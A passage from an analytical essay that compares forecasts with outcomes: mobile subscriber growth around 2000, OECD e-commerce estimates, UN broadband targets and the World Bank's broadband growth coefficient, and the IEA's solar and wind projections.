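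The longest-range forecasts came from the UMTS Forum, an industry body that promoted third-generation (3G) networks, which were designed to carry internet data as well as calls. Watson (1999), in *UMTS Forum Report to 3GPP TSG SA (Plenary) #3 On Spectrum Activities*, told the engineers writing the technical standards that the Forum expected 940 million users in 2005 and 1,730 million in 2010. A year later, the UMTS Forum's *IMT-2000 Spectrum* raised the 2010 figure to about 2 billion. The ITU included that paper in the press material for its 2000 radio conference in Istanbul.

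Market researchers' forecasts were still too low several years later. UMTS World reproduces a mid-2003 forecast by the research firm The Research Room, and The Daily Star (2005) reported that another firm, Informa, expected subscribers to approach 3 billion by the end of 2010. The table compares all these forecasts with the ITU's counts of 2.2 billion subscriptions in 2005 and 5.3 billion in 2010.

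| Forecaster and date | Year forecast | Forecast (million) | Forecast divided by count | Growth per year, forecast | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMTS Forum, April 1999 | 2005 | 940 | 0.43 | 17% | 32% |
| UMTS Forum, April 1999 | 2010 | 1,730 | 0.33 | 15% | 27% |
| UMTS Forum, 2000 | 2010 | about 2,000 | 0.38 | 14% | 24% |
| The Research Room, mid-2003 | 2005 | 1,494 | 0.68 | 11% | 26% |
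| Informa, August 2005 | 2010 | under 3,000 | 0.57 | 6% | 19% |

Every forecast underestimated annual growth by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The growth rates start from the last year-end count before each forecast, except Informa's, which start from the end of 2005.

Some of the gap comes from differences in what was counted. The UMTS Forum forecast users, while the ITU counts subscriptions, and one person can hold several. But even if every user in 2010 had held two subscriptions, there would have been 2.65 billion users, 53% more than the 1999 forecast. The Research Room's series covers only 77 countries, and its figure for 2003 was 7% below the ITU's worldwide count. Raising its 2005 forecast to correct for that shortfall gives 1.6 billion, which is still 27% too low.

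The UMTS Forum beat the simplest baselines. Mobile subscribers grew by about 52% a year from 1990 to 1998. Extending that growth rate would have given forecasts of 5.8 billion subscribers in 2005 and 47 billion in 2010, or about seven for every person alive. The 2005 error would have been slightly larger than the UMTS Forum's in log terms.

A better baseline is an S-curve with a ceiling. Suppose a forecaster in early 1999 had fitted a logistic curve to the mobile phone counts for 1997 and 1998, assuming a ceiling of one phone per person, or 6 billion. The forecast would have been 3.0 billion for 2005, a third too high, and 5.3 billion for 2010, equal to the ITU's count. The exact match is luck, because population kept growing and subscriptions later passed one per person in many countries. With a ceiling of 2 billion, the same method gives 1.6 billion for 2005 and just under 2 billion for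 2010, close to the forecast the UMTS Forum published in 2000. By 2010, almost the whole difference between a good forecast and a bad one came from the assumed ceiling. Forecasters could not estimate that ceiling from the subscriber counts of the 1990s and had to judge how many of the world's poor would ever own a phone.

### Why so many more people bought phones

Prepaid billing opened mobile service to people who could not get a monthly contract. Under a contract, customers make calls before paying for them, so the company wants proof of income and often a bank account. Prepaid customers buy credit first, so the company loses nothing if they stop paying. Millicom, a Luxembourg company that had invested in more than two dozen mobile operators in developing countries, had 57% of its Latin American subscribers on prepaid plans by the end of 1998. It described them as people who would not otherwise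 have been "economically eligible for telephony service". ITU quoted this description in 1999 in its *Electronic Bibliography*, the notes to its own report. Forecasters who estimated the market from the number of households able to sign a contract would have left these people out.

The average price of a mobile call in OECD countries also fell, from 56 US cents a minute in 1989 to 40 cents in 1999, but it was still about four times the price of a fixed call, according to *Report says mobile to dominate within five years* (Gregson, 1999). That left a lot of room for cuts once competitors entered a market. Switzerland had some of the highest prices in the world until a second operator, diAx, opened on Christmas Eve 1998 and charged half as much as Swisscom for 100 minutes. diAx signed up 300,000 customers in six months, and Swisscom cut its prices three times in less than a year. Phones had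 also become cheaper and lighter. The ITU noted in 2000 that a mobile network cost much less to install and run than a fixed one, and expected call prices to keep falling.

Michael Minges, who co-wrote the ITU's 1999 report, told Gregson that mobile phones could overtake fixed lines much sooner if prices fell. The ITU expected more competition, but it still published the date implied by current trends and mentioned the effect of cheaper calls only as a qualification. This is a common way for well-informed forecasts to go wrong, because readers remember the date and not the qualification.

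In 2005 Mark Newman, Informa's chief researcher, said the industry had tended to underestimate subscribers and had been over-optimistic about revenue per user. Cheaper calls explain both errors, because each price cut reduced the average bill and brought in people who had not been able to afford the old price. Operators had hoped 3G would raise revenue per user, but new entrants priced voice calls low to attract customers.

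The third cause was that forecasters had little information about poor countries, or left them out. The UMTS Forum took its 1999 figures from a study of the future mobile market "with a focus on Western Europe", and its chart of world subscribers groups everywhere outside the EU, North America and the Asia-Pacific region as "rest of world". The Research Room covered 77 countries, probably the larger and richer ones, while the ITU's own database covered more than 200 economies.

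Combining rich and poor countries in one world total probably misled forecasters most in 2003. Rich countries were approaching saturation while much of the poor world was just starting. Worldwide, companies had added 237 million mobile subscribers in 2000, 208 million in 2001 and 180 million in 2002, which looks like the upper half of an S-curve. The Research Room therefore expected about 120 million more in 2004 and fewer each year after that, but subscriptions grew by about 425 million a year in 2004 and 2005. Sandberg and colleagues found that early S-curve fits tend to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast, and the real slowdown in rich countries would have made that mistake more likely.

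Incentives do not explain the errors the way they may have for electricity. The UMTS Forum wanted governments to set aside more radio spectrum, and forecasting more users would have helped its case, but its forecasts were too low by a factor of about three.

### Spectrum, licences and reform

The UMTS Forum's forecast directly informed an official decision. To estimate traffic, its engineers multiplied the density of potential users in places such as city offices and busy streets by the share expected to use each service, the number of calls in the busiest hour and the data each call required. They then divided the traffic by the capacity of a cell, which gave 403 megahertz (MHz) for Western Europe in 2005 and 582 MHz in 2010, including spectrum that older networks already used. In March 1999 an ITU task group meeting in Fortaleza, Brazil, agreed that 3G would need another 160 MHz worldwide.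 The ITU's governments then put the choice of bands on the agenda for Istanbul. The UMTS Forum welcomed the decision as in line with its forecasts.

The low forecast of world subscribers did less harm to the spectrum calculation than might be expected, because that calculation depended on the busiest parts of European cities and hardly at all on African villages. It depended much more on untested assumptions about data use, and for 2010 the engineers allotted 312 MHz to multimedia services and 230 MHz to speech.

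The same exercise put the spectrum needed for satellite phones in 2005 at 250 MHz, for an expected 11.5 million users. That is about 22 hertz per user, against 0.4 for ordinary mobile phones. According to ITU (2000), preparatory reports for its radio conferences had put the satellite requirement at 150 to 300 MHz by 2005 and 500 MHz by 2010. Four months after the UMTS Forum presented its figures, the satellite phone companies Iridium and ICO both filed for bankruptcy. Cheap cellular networks were reaching many of the customers that satellite companies had counted on, so forecasters who underestimated cellular growth were likely to overestimate demand for satellite phones.

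Governments also sold licences on the basis of expected growth. In Brazil, sales of mobile licences raised nearly as much as the $19 billion the government received for its stake in Telebrás, the national phone company. The ITU remarked that buyers had paid almost as much for a speculative opportunity as for assets built up over decades. A trade journalist quoted in the ITU's notes wrote that regulators were leading the push towards 3G "with an eye to the proceeds from spectrum auctions". Finland, the first country to license 3G networks, chose the winners by their finances, reliability and plans for the service.

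The companies that bought licences needed revenue, and the forecasts of it were generous. RCR Wireless' *UMTS Forum makes 3G predictions* reported that the forum expected 3G to earn operators more than $300 billion a year by 2010, with an average customer spending $30 a month, which implies at least 830 million 3G customers. When the outlook changed in 2001, the forum pushed back its forecast of early take-up but made only small changes to the long-term figures. Slides from UMTS Forum (2001) show that it estimated 3G subscribers from existing forecasts of all mobile subscribers, so the agreement between the two sets of numbers was not evidence for either.

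Telecom reform mostly came before the forecasts and is better seen as a cause of the growth they missed. The number of countries with a separate telecom regulator rose from ten at the start of the 1990s to 84 by August 1999, and more than 150 countries passed or changed telecom laws over the same period. Mobile service was often the first part of the industry governments opened to private owners and competition. A forecaster who extrapolated from the years of state monopoly would have missed the effect of these reforms.

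### Whose numbers the OECD used for internet commerce

The OECD had a harder task, because in 1997 nobody had official statistics on internet commerce. *Measuring Electronic Commerce* (1997) compared estimates from private firms. The OECD's best-known figures appear in *Growth of Electronic Commerce* (1999), the first chapter of *The Economic and Social Impact of Electronic Commerce*. It estimated worldwide sales at $26 billion in 1997 and forecast $330 billion in 2001–02 and $1 trillion in 2003–05.

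The OECD took these figures from consultancies and market research firms. It had about a dozen estimates to choose from, called them "very speculative" and said that the ones it used were among the highest. It chose them partly because they covered the whole world and included sales both to consumers and between businesses, which was a reasonable basis for the choice.

Other forecasts from the same period did not all count the same transactions. In December 1998 the research firm Forrester forecast that online trade between US businesses would reach $1.3 trillion in 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998). Six months later IDC forecast a smaller total, a little over $1 trillion, for all web commerce worldwide in 2003 (Internet News' *Internet Commerce to Top $1 Trillion by 2003* (1999)).

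Estimates of past online activity were no more consistent than forecasts. The *E-Commerce and Development Report 2001* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists five private estimates of worldwide online trade between businesses in 2000, ranging from $200 billion (Morgan Stanley) to $604 billion (Forrester). Internet users should be easier to count, but estimates for Asia that year ranged from 40 million to 82 million.

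These estimates are the closest available measure of the outcome for the OECD's near-term forecast. An increase from $26 billion in 1997 to $330 billion in 2001–02 implies growth of 66% to 89% a year and a total of about $120 to $175 billion in 2000. Even the lowest estimate for 2000 was higher, and it left out sales to consumers. The ratio of forecast to outcome is therefore between 0.2 and 0.9. The 2000 estimates imply growth of 97% to 185% a year from 1997. On these figures the OECD's forecast was too low, even though it had picked from the top of the range. But some of the firms estimating the outcome also sold the forecasts, and there was no official count to correct their estimates.

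The trillion-dollar forecast is even harder to score, because the result depends on whether to count orders that companies send each other over older private networks, which large manufacturers had used for years before the web, and whether to count every sale along a supply chain. If a steelmaker, a parts maker and a car company all sell online, the total includes the same steel three times, so it can't be compared directly with the size of the economy. *E-Commerce Statistics* (Tehan, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the value of e-commerce as still small relative to the economy but growing strongly despite a downturn. That casts some doubt on Forrester's $1.3 trillion for the same year, but it is too vague to refute it.

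The OECD responded to the confusion by setting up a group of statisticians in April 1999 to work on definitions. The group prepared *Defining and Measuring E-Commerce* (1999) for a forum in Paris that October. In 2000 OECD members adopted two definitions, a narrow one for orders placed over the internet and a broad one for orders placed over any computer network. National statistical offices could then start counting, but the forecasts had already been published with no indication of which definition applied.

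## Internet access targets and promised economic growth, 2003 to 2026

Since 2003, governments and UN agencies have set targets for the share of the world's population that should be online by given dates. To persuade finance ministries, they often quoted a World Bank estimate that broadband makes economies grow faster. The world missed the first targets by a wide margin and came very close to the later ones. The growth estimate has proved less reliable.

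### The targets and the outcomes

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. It set ten targets for 2015, and the broadest was that more than half the world's people should have information and communication technologies "within their reach". Like the Maitland commission before it, the summit did not define "reach".

In 2014, the target could be counted as met or missed, depending on whether it was measured by mobile coverage or internet use. At a review meeting that year, the ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, said that almost everyone lived within range of a mobile network and that nearly 3 billion people were online, according to Satellite Markets' *World Summit on the Information Society up for 10-year Review*. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, told the same meeting that 60% of people had no internet access, and TelecomTV judged in *As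 the latest WSIS meeting closes* that the target would probably be missed. Mobile coverage had met the target long before, but internet use did not pass half the world's population until about 2018.

Later targets were numerical. In 2010 the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, set up the Broadband Commission. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Carlos Slim, the Mexican telecoms billionaire, chaired it, and many of its members ran phone or network equipment companies. In 2011 it set targets for 2015, and in 2018 it set targets for 2025.

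Touré called the 2015 targets "ambitious but achievable", according to the ITU. But the Broadband Commission's *Broadband Targets for 2015* states that the targets for internet use were higher than the ITU would forecast. Missing them was therefore not a forecasting error, and the Commission deserves credit for disclosing the difference in advance.

The table compares each target with the outcome. It also compares the annual rise needed to meet the target with the annual rise in the years before (2005 to 2010 for the first group, 2010 to 2018 for the second).

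| Target | Start | Outcome | Rise needed (points a year) | Earlier rise (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the world with technologies "within reach", 2015 | undefined | nearly all by mobile coverage, 43% by internet use | – | – |
| 60% of the world online, 2015 | 30% | 43% | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% of developing countries online, 2015 | 21% | 35% | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 15% of least developed countries online, 2015 | 5% | 9.5% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
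| 40% of households in developing countries connected, 2015 | 16% | 34% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Universal, affordable internet in least developed countries, 2020 | – | 88% covered in 2025, at 6.1% of income in 2026 | – | – |
| 75% of the world online, 2025 | 51% | 74% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 65% of developing countries online, 2025 | 45% | about 70% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 35% of least developed countries online, 2025 | 20% | 34% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

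The 2015 outcomes are the ITU's estimates from that year. The 2025 outcomes come from its 2025 and 2026 editions, except the figure of about 70%, which is derived below. The UN's list of least developed countries includes more than 40 of the world's poorest.

To meet the 2015 targets, internet use had to grow more than twice as fast as before, but its pace barely changed. A straight-line projection of the earlier growth would have given 44% for the world, 34% for developing countries and 9% for the least developed countries, all within about one percentage point of the actual figures. Household connections grew much faster than before but still fell six percentage points short of their target.

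The 2025 targets were close to the existing trend. If that trend had continued, 69% of the world's population would have been online in 2025. The actual share was 74%, probably in part because the pandemic pushed school and work online. The world passed 75% a year late, in 2026, when 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the population, were online, according to the ITU (2026).

The world had almost met the Broadband Commission's target for digital financial services when the Commission set it. The target was for 40% of the world's population to use these services by 2025. The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that 52% of adults, or about 39% of the whole population, made or received digital payments in 2017. By 2021 the share of adults was 64%, according to the Commission's *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets*.

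Other targets can't be scored for lack of data. The Commission wanted 60% of young people and adults to have basic digital skills, but only eight countries have given the ITU data on overall skill levels. It also wanted to improve the connectivity of small firms by 50% in each sector, but most poorer countries don't even know how many of their firms are online.

### Affordable for whom

The remaining targets concern price. The Commission wanted basic broadband in developing countries to cost less than 5% of average monthly income by 2015 and less than 2% by 2025. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) reports that 54 low- and middle-income economies, about four in ten, met the 2% limit for mobile or fixed broadband in 2025.

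A year earlier, ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband Advocacy Targets* (2025) had counted 65, about half. The ITU had raised the data allowance in its standard mobile package from 2 to 5 gigabytes a month, so it was pricing a larger product, and prices had not risen. On the new package, the number of economies worldwide that met the limit for mobile broadband rose by six, to 130 out of 205.

The Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, set a separate target for the least developed countries, to "strive to provide universal and affordable access to the Internet" there by 2020. In 2026 the median price of mobile broadband in these countries was still 6.1% of income, three times the Commission's 2% limit. In 2025, 12% of their people lived beyond the range of any mobile broadband network. The ITU describes this as falling short of the goal.

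### The outcome is an estimate too

The one-point miss for the world in 2025 is smaller than the ITU's usual revisions. Few countries run household surveys of internet use every year, and results can take two years or more to appear. The ITU fills the gaps with models based on subscriptions, prices and national income. For the current year, it projects each country's use from past growth in that country and in countries at a similar level. The first "outcome" for any year is therefore a short-range forecast based on past growth.

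These estimates can be off by several percentage points. The ITU first estimated that 5.5 billion people, or 68% of the world's population, used the internet in 2024. A year later it raised that figure to 5.8 billion, or 71% (ITU, 2025). Reaching the 2025 target of 75% therefore required seven percentage points of growth in one year by the first estimate, but only four by the second.

In the least developed countries, by contrast, the estimate for 2024 was revised down. The first estimate was 35%, which met the 2025 target a year early. The 2025 edition gave 34% for 2025 after growth of 7.4%, which implies about 32% for 2024. The 2025 figure was therefore one point below the target.

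The 2026 edition may have reversed this result again. Internet use in low-income countries was 23% in the 2025 edition and 32% in the new one, far too large a rise for one year. Use in cities appears to have fallen from 85% to 82%, which is just as implausible. Most low-income countries are on the UN's list of least developed countries, so the ITU has probably raised its estimate for that group as well, perhaps to above 35% for 2025.

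The gender equality target was missed in every edition of the data, but reported progress toward it varied. In June 2025, the ITU and UNESCO reported that the ratio of women's to men's internet use had risen from 0.90 in 2019 to 0.94 in 2024, and concluded that the gap was narrowing. Five months later, the ITU put the ratio at 0.92 in both 2019 and 2025 and reported no progress. Its 2026 figure is 0.94.

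Some published figures are inconsistent. ITU and UNESCO report that 54% of people in low- and middle-income countries were online in 2024, well below the 65% target for 2025. But they also report 68% for the world and 93% for high-income countries, where about one person in six lives. Those two figures imply about 63% for everyone else. The same calculation with the 2025 figures gives about 70%, so the target was almost certainly met.

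Changing the definition of "online" affects the score much more than any revision does. Pham, in *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could widen global AI divide* (2026), reports an estimate from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, that 3.1 billion people live within mobile broadband coverage but remain offline. The ITU counts 2 billion people offline in total. The GSMA's figure implies that only about 60% of the world is online, probably because it counts only people with their own mobile internet subscription, while the ITU includes anyone who borrows a phone or uses a computer at work.

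### Ten more lines, one more point of growth

The case for spending public money on these targets rested partly on Qiang, Rossotto and Kimura (2009), *Economic Impacts of Broadband*, a chapter in a World Bank report. They used data from 120 countries for 1980 to 2006 to estimate an equation of this form:

growth = a + b₁ · (income in 1980) + b₂ · (investment share) + b₃ · (broadband lines per 100 people) + b₄ · (primary school enrolment in 1980) + regional terms + error

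Growth is the average annual growth of income per person over the whole period, and the regional terms account for the different growth records of sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. The estimate of b₃ was 0.121 for rich countries and 0.138 for developing ones, so ten more broadband lines per 100 people were associated with 1.21 and 1.38 percentage points of extra growth a year, respectively. The same method gave smaller effects in developing countries for fixed telephones (0.73 points), mobile phones (0.81) and internet use (1.12).

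The figure for developing countries was the least certain. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, while every other result was significant at the 1% level. Developing countries also had only a few broadband lines per 100 people in 2006, so estimating the effect of ten more meant extrapolating beyond almost all the data.

The larger problem is cause and effect. Countries that grow faster can afford more broadband, and good government or open markets may raise both growth and broadband use. Controlling for income in 1980 doesn't solve this, because a country that was poor in 1980 and then boomed, such as South Korea, would still have both high growth and a lot of broadband by 2006. The timing makes the problem worse, because about 20 of the 27 years of growth in the equation came before 2000, when hardly anyone had broadband.

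Taken literally, the coefficients also predict growth that did not happen. High-income countries now have 39 fixed broadband lines per 100 people. At 0.121 percentage points of growth for each line per 100 people, that would add 4.7 points to their annual growth, but they have grown more slowly since 2000 than in the two decades before.

### Better estimates

*Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck, Kretschmer and Woessmann, 2011) avoided the problem of reverse causation in its study of 25 OECD countries from 1996 to 2007. Early broadband mostly ran over existing telephone wires and television cables, so countries that had built large telephone and cable networks could roll it out faster, for reasons unrelated to their growth in the 2000s. The study used the size of those older networks to predict an S-curve of broadband adoption for each country, then related growth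 to predicted rather than actual adoption.

"Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth" (Czernich et al., 2011) found that ten more broadband lines per 100 people raised annual growth in GDP per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. This is about the same as the World Bank's figure and the best evidence for it. The paper used the reach of older telephone and cable TV networks to predict broadband adoption, which works only if those networks affected growth through broadband alone. Its sample also includes no poor countries and ends just before the 2008 financial crisis.

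Koutroumpis (2009), in *The Economic Impact of Broadband on Growth*, jointly modelled broadband supply, demand and effect on output in 22 OECD countries. The effect was strongest where broadband was already widespread. This is a reason to doubt the larger benefit that the World Bank's coefficients suggest for countries with hardly any lines.

A later ITU study, Katz and Callorda's *The Economic Contribution of Broadband, Digitization and ICT Regulation* (2018), also found economic gains from broadband. It used a similar set of linked equations for 139 countries and estimated that a 10% increase in fixed broadband lines raised income per person by about 0.8%, while a 10% increase in mobile broadband raised it by about 1.5%. Fixed broadband had a larger effect in richer countries, and mobile broadband had a larger effect in poorer ones.

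These percentages are one-time gains in the level of income, whereas the World Bank's figure is extra growth every year. If a rich country goes from 20 to 30 lines per 100 people, a 50% increase, Katz and Callorda's result implies income about 3% higher. The World Bank's implies income about 13% higher after ten years, and the gap between the two estimates keeps widening after that. The same distinction matters for estimates of what AI will add to productivity.

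Studies of single events offer the cleanest evidence for poor countries. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared places connected to the land cable network with places that weren't, before and after undersea cables reached the coast. Across 12 countries, employment rose in the connected places, with little sign that jobs had moved from elsewhere. These gains do not translate into an estimate of national growth in percentage points.

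### How the figure travelled

The estimate lost its qualifications as others repeated it. In its first report, in 2010, the Broadband Commission told world leaders to expect an average of 1.3% of additional growth for every 10% increase in broadband penetration. The original estimate was for an increase of ten lines per 100 people, whereas a 10% increase in a country with two lines per 100 people adds only one line for every 500. The Commission also presented an association across countries as growth that a government could expect.

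The figure then appeared in national broadband plans. Nigeria's plan for 2013 to 2018 cited it in support of its targets, and Nigerian officials still quote it. The country's next plan aimed for 70% broadband penetration by 2025, but reported penetration was 55.67% in July 2026, according to THISDAYLIVE's *With 55.67% Broadband Penetration, Nigeria Still Far from Achieving 70% Target* (2026). Almost all of that is mobile broadband, which the World Bank's coefficient for broadband lines did not cover. Applying the coefficient anyway gives 7.7 points of extra growth a year, yet Nigeria's economy grew by less than 5% in every year from 2015 to 2025. Falling oil prices explain much of that weakness, but a benefit of this size would have been hard to miss in the growth figures.

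The ITU had reason to be more careful by 2012, when it published Katz's *Impact of Broadband on the Economy*, a review that compared the World Bank's estimate of 1.38 with others, some several times smaller. A finance minister who saw the range would have had a much weaker basis for a revenue forecast than one who saw only the World Bank's figure.

A chapter by the ITU (2021) also quoted an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the internet economy could make up 5.2% of Africa's GDP by 2025. This estimate measures the size of a sector, and some of the sector's sales replace offline sales, so it doesn't show how much richer the internet makes people.

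### Digital Dividends

The World Bank took a more sober view in its *World Development Report 2016: Digital Dividends*. It counted 3.2 billion internet users, more than three times as many as in 2005, but found that the broader benefits for growth, jobs and public services had lagged behind. Nearly 60% of the world's people were still offline. Productivity growth had slowed around the world in the years when the technology spread fastest.

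The Bank's explanation was that the internet brings benefits only alongside what it called "analog complements", chiefly competition, skills and accountable government. Online retailers can cut prices, but they may never open where regulation protects established shops. Software can take over routine tasks and free workers for better ones, but workers without the skills for those jobs may end up with lower pay. Governments can use the same systems to provide services online or to watch their citizens. The report's automation figure, which attracted more attention, is a separate estimate of how exposed jobs are to automation.

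If the Bank was right, no single coefficient could hold for 120 countries, because the effect of ten more lines would depend on what else each country had. The evidence for the lag is inconclusive, though, because the financial crisis also slowed productivity and nobody can observe the same decade without the internet. The slowdown is strong evidence against a large, automatic gain, but it gives little indication of how much smaller the real gain was.

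The Broadband Commission's targets expired at the end of 2025. That year, ITU and UNESCO wrote that governments' belief that broadband would drive economic recovery had been "broadly justified", citing fifteen years of fairly consistent growth and the size of today's technology companies. But economies also grew before broadband, and the value of a few companies, mostly American, is weak evidence of growth in the countries the targets were meant to help.

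## Solar and wind power in the World Energy Outlook, 1994 to 2026

For about two decades, the IEA's projections for solar power were too low. Almost every edition of its World Energy Outlook projected that the world would keep installing solar panels at about the current pace for decades, but the pace rose almost every year. Its wind projections were also too low, by smaller margins. The same editions projected total energy demand well, so the solar errors need a more specific explanation than generally bad modelling.

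### Flat lines, edition by edition

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, drew the chart that made the pattern famous. It shows the world's annual solar additions rising steeply, while each edition's projection starts from the latest, higher figure and runs almost level. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) includes the version for the 2018 edition, which projected that annual additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, below the roughly 99 GW installed in 2017. The NERC fan of American electricity projections shows the opposite error, with successive projections rising too steeply.

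| WEO edition | Projection for solar | Implied additions (GW a year) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in 2024 | about 8, up to 2017 | 180 GW in early 2015 |
| 2012 | just over 600 GW in 2035 | 22 | 2,900 GW at the end of 2025 |
| 2014 | 930 GW in 2040 | 29 | 2,900 GW at the end of 2025 |
| 2015 | steady additions | 34 | about 50 GW added in 2015 |
| 2018 | slowly falling additions | 90 by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
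| 2025 | steady additions | 540, on average to 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |

The 2010 projection comes from edie (2015), the 2012 one from Energy Matters' *Solar PV To Grow 26-Fold By 2035 (Maybe More)* (2012) and the 2014 one from PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot*. The later rates come from Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, pv magazine and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The 540 GW figure probably belongs to the Current Policies Scenario. The IEA's count of actual additions in 2025 comes from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and the total comes from de l'Epine (2026), who manages market reporting for the IEA's solar research programme.

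Forecasts of electricity generation, in terawatt-hours (TWh), show the same gap. The 2011 edition projected that solar generation would rise from 20 TWh in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, or 15% a year, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). The market research firm EuPD Research called this too low at the time. Solar generation instead grew by 36% a year and reached about 2,800 TWh in 2025, nearly four times the projection for 2035. The IEA's *Renewable energy outlook* (2012), a chapter of the 2012 edition, projected that solar would supply 7.5% of *renewable* electricity in 2035. In 2025 it supplied more than 8% of all electricity.

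### The 2010 edition, worked through

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* (2010) introduced a new central case, the New Policies Scenario, which assumed that governments would also carry out policies they had announced. Earlier editions had counted only measures already taken. This change should have raised the solar projections.

According to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), the edition estimated that the world would install less than 10 GW of solar a year, which would have brought the total to around 85 GW by the end of 2017. The actual total was 402 GW, so the projection was 79% too low (a log ratio of −1.55). Over the seven years, the ratio of projected to actual capacity fell by about a fifth a year on average.

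The data available in 2010 help show whether anyone could have forecast solar growth better. The world had about 23 GW of solar at the end of 2009, up from about 4 GW five years earlier, and had installed about 7 GW during 2009.

| Projection for the end of 2017 | GW | Percentage error | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 edition | 85 | −79% | −1.55 |
| No change in total capacity | 23 | −94% | −2.86 |
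| Same additions every year as in 2009 | 79 | −80% | −1.63 |
| Same percentage growth as in 2004–2009 (42% a year) | 380 | −6% | −0.06 |
| Outcome | 402 | | |

The IEA's large simulation model gave almost the same forecast as assuming that annual installations would stay at the previous year's level for eight years. Assuming that the growth rate would continue gave a forecast within 6% of the actual figure.

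That near-hit was partly luck, and the growth rule did worse the next time. Solar capacity grew by 35% a year from 67 GW at the end of 2011 to the end of 2017. Eight more years at that pace would have produced about 4,400 GW by the end of 2025, which is 51% too high. The 2018 edition projected additions of no more than 99 GW a year, which implied at most 1,200 GW, or 59% too low. In log terms, the error was +0.41 for the growth rule and −0.88 for the 2018 edition. Solar growth was already slowing, and it averaged 28% a year over those eight years. A careful forecaster would have allowed for some slowing, but the 2018 edition projected a much sharper slowdown than the one that occurred.

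### Wind

Early wind projections were about as bad. According to edie, wind capacity in 2010 was at least 2.6 times what the 2002 edition had projected and had already reached that edition's projection for 2030.

Later wind projections were closer. According to Breyer, the 2015 edition assumed that about 40 GW of wind would be installed worldwide each year. The world had installed 51 GW in 2014, and it installed 52.6 GW in 2017. The IEA was right that annual additions would stay flat, but its figure was about a quarter too low. Assuming flat additions made the solar projections badly wrong, but it caused only a moderate error for wind because wind power was no longer growing exponentially.

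### Who has checked, and what the IEA got right

De Vos and de Jager (2014), in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*, pointed out that annual publication makes it easy to compare past projections with outcomes, and that scenario builders rarely enjoy such comparisons. Outsiders have done most of them.

In a study for the Energy Watch Group, an advocacy network that favors renewable energy, Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) reviewed fifteen editions published between 1994 and 2014. They concluded that the IEA had assumed linear growth in solar and wind power when growth was actually exponential. In a study for the University of Technology Sydney, Sven Teske (2020) examined the editions since 2000. He found that they had underestimated renewables, overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture, and left out offshore wind until it was already supplying a good deal of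 electricity.

The widest of these reviews, by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer (2025) of LUT University in Finland, covers the editions from 1993 to 2022. They distinguish outlook scenarios, which project from current policies, from normative scenarios, which work back from a goal such as limiting warming. They report in pv magazine that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar were far too low in both types of scenario.

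These reviewers are not neutral or fully independent of each other. Breyer co-wrote two of the three reviews, and his group publishes its own scenarios, with about four times as much solar in 2050 as the IEA's most ambitious case. Teske worked for Greenpeace in 2010. But their method is to subtract the projected figures from the actual ones, and readers without that stake get the same answer. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke, an American policy scholar who thinks the IEA's climate scenarios aim for too little energy use, also found from the Lopez data that solar had far exceeded the projections.

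Pielke found that the outlook scenarios came close to actual total energy demand. World demand has risen in an almost straight line, interrupted by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so extending the past trend would also have worked well. The normative scenarios projected that demand would level off from about 2020, which has not happened.

Accurate world totals also hide errors that cancel out. Six editions from 1994 to 2004 included projections for 2010. They were right about population growth and fairly close on energy demand and carbon dioxide emissions in most regions, but their demand and emissions figures for China were far too low. The 2004 edition's projection of China's energy demand in 2010 was about half the actual figure, which had already reached the level projected for 2030.

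The IEA's forecasts of Chinese energy demand were wrong mainly because China's economy grew faster than even the highest projection. Energy use per unit of output fell by 35%, against an average projection of 30%. With the right growth rate, the forecasts would have been close, so the IEA's model of Chinese energy demand performed adequately.

Electricity consumption grew by less than the lowest of the six projections everywhere except China, so the IEA overestimated it, as power companies had in the 1960s and 1970s. In China it grew by 354%, more than the highest projection. The editions of 2006 to 2008 also projected a steep rise in coal-fired generation, but the IEA had cut that projection sharply by 2010.

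The World Energy Outlook projected too little renewable power and too much electricity demand, so it greatly overestimated the market for fossil and nuclear power. By 2010, all eight regions in the comparison, from the OECD to Africa, had passed the renewable share of electricity that the 2000 edition projected for 2020. Later editions kept correcting in the same direction. Between 2006 and 2018, the IEA cut its projection of the OECD's energy emissions in 2030 by 31% and raised India's by 66%, while the world figure fell by only about 8%.

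### Why the solar numbers stayed low

Critics most often attribute the Outlook's errors to its projecting linear growth, but this mostly restates the error. It is harder to explain what in the model or its inputs kept producing linear projections.

Outdated data explain a little of the error in the solar forecasts. Energy Watch Group's *IEA creates misleading future scenarios for solar power generation* complained that the 2015 edition ignored the market's growth in 2014 and the record year then under way. When a technology grows by 35% a year, starting from figures that are a year old lowers a forecast by about 26%, but the 2010 edition was off by 79%.

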